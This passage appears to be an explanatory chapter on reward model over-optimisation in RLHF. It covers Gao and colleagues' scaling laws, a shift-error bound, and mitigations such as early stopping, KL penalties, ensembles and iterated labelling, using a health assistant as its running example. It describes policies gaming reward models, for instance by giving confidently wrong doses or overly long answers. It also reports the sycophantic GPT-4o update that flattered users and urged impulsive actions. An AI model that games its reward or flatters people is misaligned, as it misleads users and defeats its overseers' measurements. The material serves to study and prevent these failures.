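Errors like these make the scores too optimistic, but they can't lower true utility, because a higher score still means higher utility on average. For utility to fall, the reward model has to make larger errors on unusual answers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's answers states a wrong dose so confidently that the reward model scores it above everything else. If the system writes N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it picks an answer with a wrong dose 1.6% of the time with N = 16, 14% with N = 147 and 63% with N = 1,000. A test set of 2,000 random pairs would contain about four such answers, so they would hardly change the model's measured accuracy.

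Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many small steps, until the policy often writes responses that the starting policy almost never wrote and no judge has compared. When care-home staff start using the assistant, their questions may happen to be ones the reward model scores inaccurately, whereas training moves the policy specifically towards the reward model's errors that raise the score.

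### The laws of 2022

Gao's team measured this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treating its scores as true utility. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

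With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and utility measured from the starting policy's average, two formulas fitted the results:

- Choosing the best of n responses: true utility = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true utility = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how fast utility rises at first, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike the training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

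As an example with invented numbers, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, and that the reward model's score rises by 1.2 points for each unit of d. The example uses a constant rate because scores in the experiments rose roughly in proportion to d.

| Responses to choose from | d | Reward model's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
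| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 responses is no better than choosing from 6. At d = 4, the score is twice as high as at the peak, but the chosen responses are no better than random ones. The peak is at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β), so halving β would double both.

The coefficients differ between the two methods. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a given value of d doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers plotted true utility against the reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

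The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was a sponge, which is correct. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado. The small reward model gave the tornado response 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. Most people would disagree, but the formulas don't cover this kind of error because the gold score is their measure of true quality.

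A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and so gained less from the training, but its true utility peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that stronger policies don't exploit a reward model sooner, though the researchers compared only two sizes. They also warn that the laws may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate their reward model, though they thought their own models were too weak to do this.

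### What more comparisons change

With more comparisons, the peak was higher and over-optimisation was weaker. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking α and β to the amount of data. Aouad's square-root-log rule addresses this gap.

They found that reward models of every size did hardly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693, when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different ones. Repeating the same labels therefore helped much less than adding new ones. This threshold probably depends on the task, since Christiano's robots learned from 700 comparisons.

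### A bound that separates shift from sampling

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the difference between how good a policy looks in training and how good it really is:

difference ≤ sampling error + C × e + clipping error

The sampling error comes from evaluating the policy on a limited number of prompts and responses. The clipping error appears when engineers cap extreme values while estimating the KL divergence. The middle term is the reward shift error. Here e is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the kinds of responses it trained on, with utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1. C measures how far the policy has moved from those responses:

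C² = average over the training responses of (probability now / probability in the training data)²

Suppose 1% of the answers in the health team's comparisons have a very confident style, and training raises their share to 50% without changing anything else. Then C² = 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 = 25.3, so C is 5.0. If e is 0.05, the shift error could be as large as 0.25, a quarter of the scale.

Testing the assistant on more questions lowers the limit on the sampling error but not the limit on the shift error. Without a KL penalty, and with one answer per question, the sampling error is at most 0.07 for 2,000 questions and 0.02 for 20,000, with 95% confidence. The limit on the shift error is 0.25 in both cases.

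New labels on the current policy's answers do reduce it. If they made up a quarter of the comparisons, about 13% of the training answers would have the confident style. C would fall to 1.5 and the limit to 0.07, provided e stayed the same. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting labels on answers close to the current policy's for this reason, but they don't derive how many to collect.

They also show that C is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. Collecting comparisons between the assistant's latest answers to parents' questions would reduce only the response factor. For care-home staff, the team would also need questions from those staff.

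The bound is hard to use as a measurement because it depends on the error in true utility, which nobody observes, and because C is infinite if the policy writes responses that the earlier policies could never have written. It is also a worst case, reached only if the reward model's errors are concentrated on the responses that have become more common. This is more likely with policy training, which makes overrated responses more common, than with an ordinary change of topic, where it would be a coincidence.

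### Stopping early

Stopping training when true utility peaks would avoid the decline. In the best-of-n example, stopping at d = 2 instead of d = 3 raises true utility from 0.75 to 1. The team can't find the peak from the reward model's score, which rises throughout, so it has to save versions of the assistant during training and ask people to compare the versions' answers.

With 200 comparisons between two versions, chance typically shifts the measured win rate by 3.5 percentage points. That many comparisons can detect a 60% preference for the newer version, but not a 52% preference. Each check costs the health team 200 dollars, so five checks would take 5% of its budget. Stopping early can't raise the peak, which depends on the reward model.

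### Limiting KL divergence

Engineers can instead penalise drift from the starting policy, as Stiennon's team did, by training on

score − λ × log(probability now / probability at the start)

If training finds the policy that maximises the average of this quantity, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/λ). When one response scores 1 point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 7.4 if λ = 0.5, but by only 1.6 if λ = 2.

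The penalty needs no new labels, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than early stopping. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model but showed no measurable gain in true utility. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. The limit can also rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

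A tight limit on KL divergence can still allow a serious error, because KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. If the assistant raises the share of confidently wrong doses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only 0.37, which is less than the 0.43 from choosing the best of three responses.

### Pessimistic scores

An ensemble can help to identify answers whose scores are unreliable. Suppose five reward models score two answers as follows.

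| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Unusual | 4.0, 0.6, 3.6, 1.1, 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

A policy trained on the models' average score learns to write the unusual answer, while one trained on their lowest score learns to write the familiar one. This pessimism also makes the second policy give up unusual answers that are better when the models disagree about them.

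Ensembles need more computing but no more labels, and the models can share most of their network, as in the DeepMind experiment. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. One is *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). One likely reason ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking is that models fitted to the same comparisons share many errors, as AI judges on a panel do.

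### New labels on the current policy's responses

Collecting new comparisons of the latest assistant's answers is the only one of these remedies that gives the reward model more information. In the confident-dose example, wrong doses would now be common enough for judges to see them. The new labels would correct the reward model only if the judges recognised the mistake, so the pharmacist should judge those pairs.

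Gao and colleagues used their second law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds together cover a distance d, and each reward model is as good as the first, repeated collection adds

β × d × log k

to the final utility. In the earlier example, one round of reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36. Two rounds that each go as far would reach 2.72, and ten would reach 13.6. Progress like that can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expected the formula to fail when k is large.

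*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling and training. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers fitted much smaller reward models to these labels and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against them. They repeated most experiments eight times. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every design they tested.

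They varied three parts of the procedure:

- The comparisons. The reward model could train on the latest round only, on all rounds together, or on a sample from all rounds that kept the total at 1,000.
- The scores. The policy could train on the latest reward model, on the average or lowest score from all the rounds' models, or on a single model made by averaging their weights.
- The starting point. Each round could begin from the original policy, from the latest one, or from a mixture.

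Pooling all the comparisons greatly improved true utility, but it also gave the last reward model four times as many labels as the other two options did, so the result doesn't show that old comparisons are as useful as new ones. The small rounds may have made pooling look especially good, since 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold Gao's team found, although the models and data were different. Pooling requires no extra labels, only longer training of the reward model, so there is little reason to discard earlier rounds.

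Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. If the first round teaches the health assistant to sound certain about everything, a better reward model in the second round may not remove the habit. Wolf and colleagues used no human judges, and their models were very small by current standards, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different for a real assistant.

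### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

New feedback also has to measure the right thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

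OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. The company says that these clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

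An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering one 2 points higher. If engineers add the clicks with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still leads by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points. If they instead make a change that halves the honest answer's lead on the main signal, it leads by 0.5. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to reward flattery. Collecting more clicks wouldn't help, just as collecting more judgements from a biased AI judge wouldn't.

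OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent this. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The tests measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had rewarded some of the same reactions, so the tests weren't an independent check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called that the wrong decision.

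ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, so feedback was plentiful and easy to collect. But a click mostly records whether a reply pleased someone at the time. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A parent may give a thumbs-up to an answer that says a child's fever is nothing to worry about, but feel differently two days later. The health team could ask a sample of users after a few days whether the advice had helped, which would produce far fewer answers but more useful ones.

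OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals or results for a version trained without the clicks, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

### Signs to watch

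The health team can look for four warning signs while it trains the assistant:

- The reward model's score rises, but people don't prefer the new answers. The team can average the win rates that the reward model predicts for 200 pairs of new and old answers, then compare the result with people's choices. If the model predicts 73% and people choose the new answers 55% of the time, the score exaggerates the improvement. If people choose them less than half the time, the assistant has probably got worse.
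- Answers keep getting longer. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. If people prefer the new answers overall but not when the old ones are about as long, the assistant may have learned little except to write more.
- The reward models in an ensemble disagree more about the current answers than about the first version's. Checking this needs no labels, so the team can do it throughout training and buy comparisons when disagreement rises. It won't reveal errors that all the models share.
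- Users' clicks improve, but the pharmacist's judgements don't. This is the check that matters most if the team ever adds clicks to the reward.

### How many labels to hold back

The health team could keep 2,000 of its 20,000 comparisons for the final test, use 6,000 before it first trains the assistant, and save 12,000 for later rounds. This merges the first three of the nine rounds of 2,000 planned earlier. Training the assistant after only 2,000 labels would be risky, because reward models in Gao's experiments had barely begun to learn at that point.

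Holding back 12,000 labels does fairly little harm to the first round. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues, using 6,000 comparisons instead of 18,000 lowers the ceiling on the assistant's gain by 5% if every judgement helps with every prompt, and by 16% if only one in a thousand responses suits a given prompt. The team can then buy labels later, on answers that don't exist yet. One later round of 2,000 would make up a quarter of the 8,000 training comparisons. In the earlier example, that share cut the limit on the shift error from 0.25 to 0.07.

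In each later round, 1,800 of the labels could compare the current assistant's answers with each other, and 200 could compare them with the previous version's answers. Those 200 show whether the last round helped. The team can then add them to the training data, because the next check will use new pairs. Each time, the team should refit the reward model on all the training comparisons so far and restart the assistant's training from its original version.

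The team doesn't have to use all six later rounds. Wolf's results suggest that the gains may shrink after about three. If two rounds in a row bring no clear improvement, the team should stop and use the remaining labels for questions about children's doses. An unspent $4,000 would buy 1,000 comparisons from the pharmacist at $4 each.
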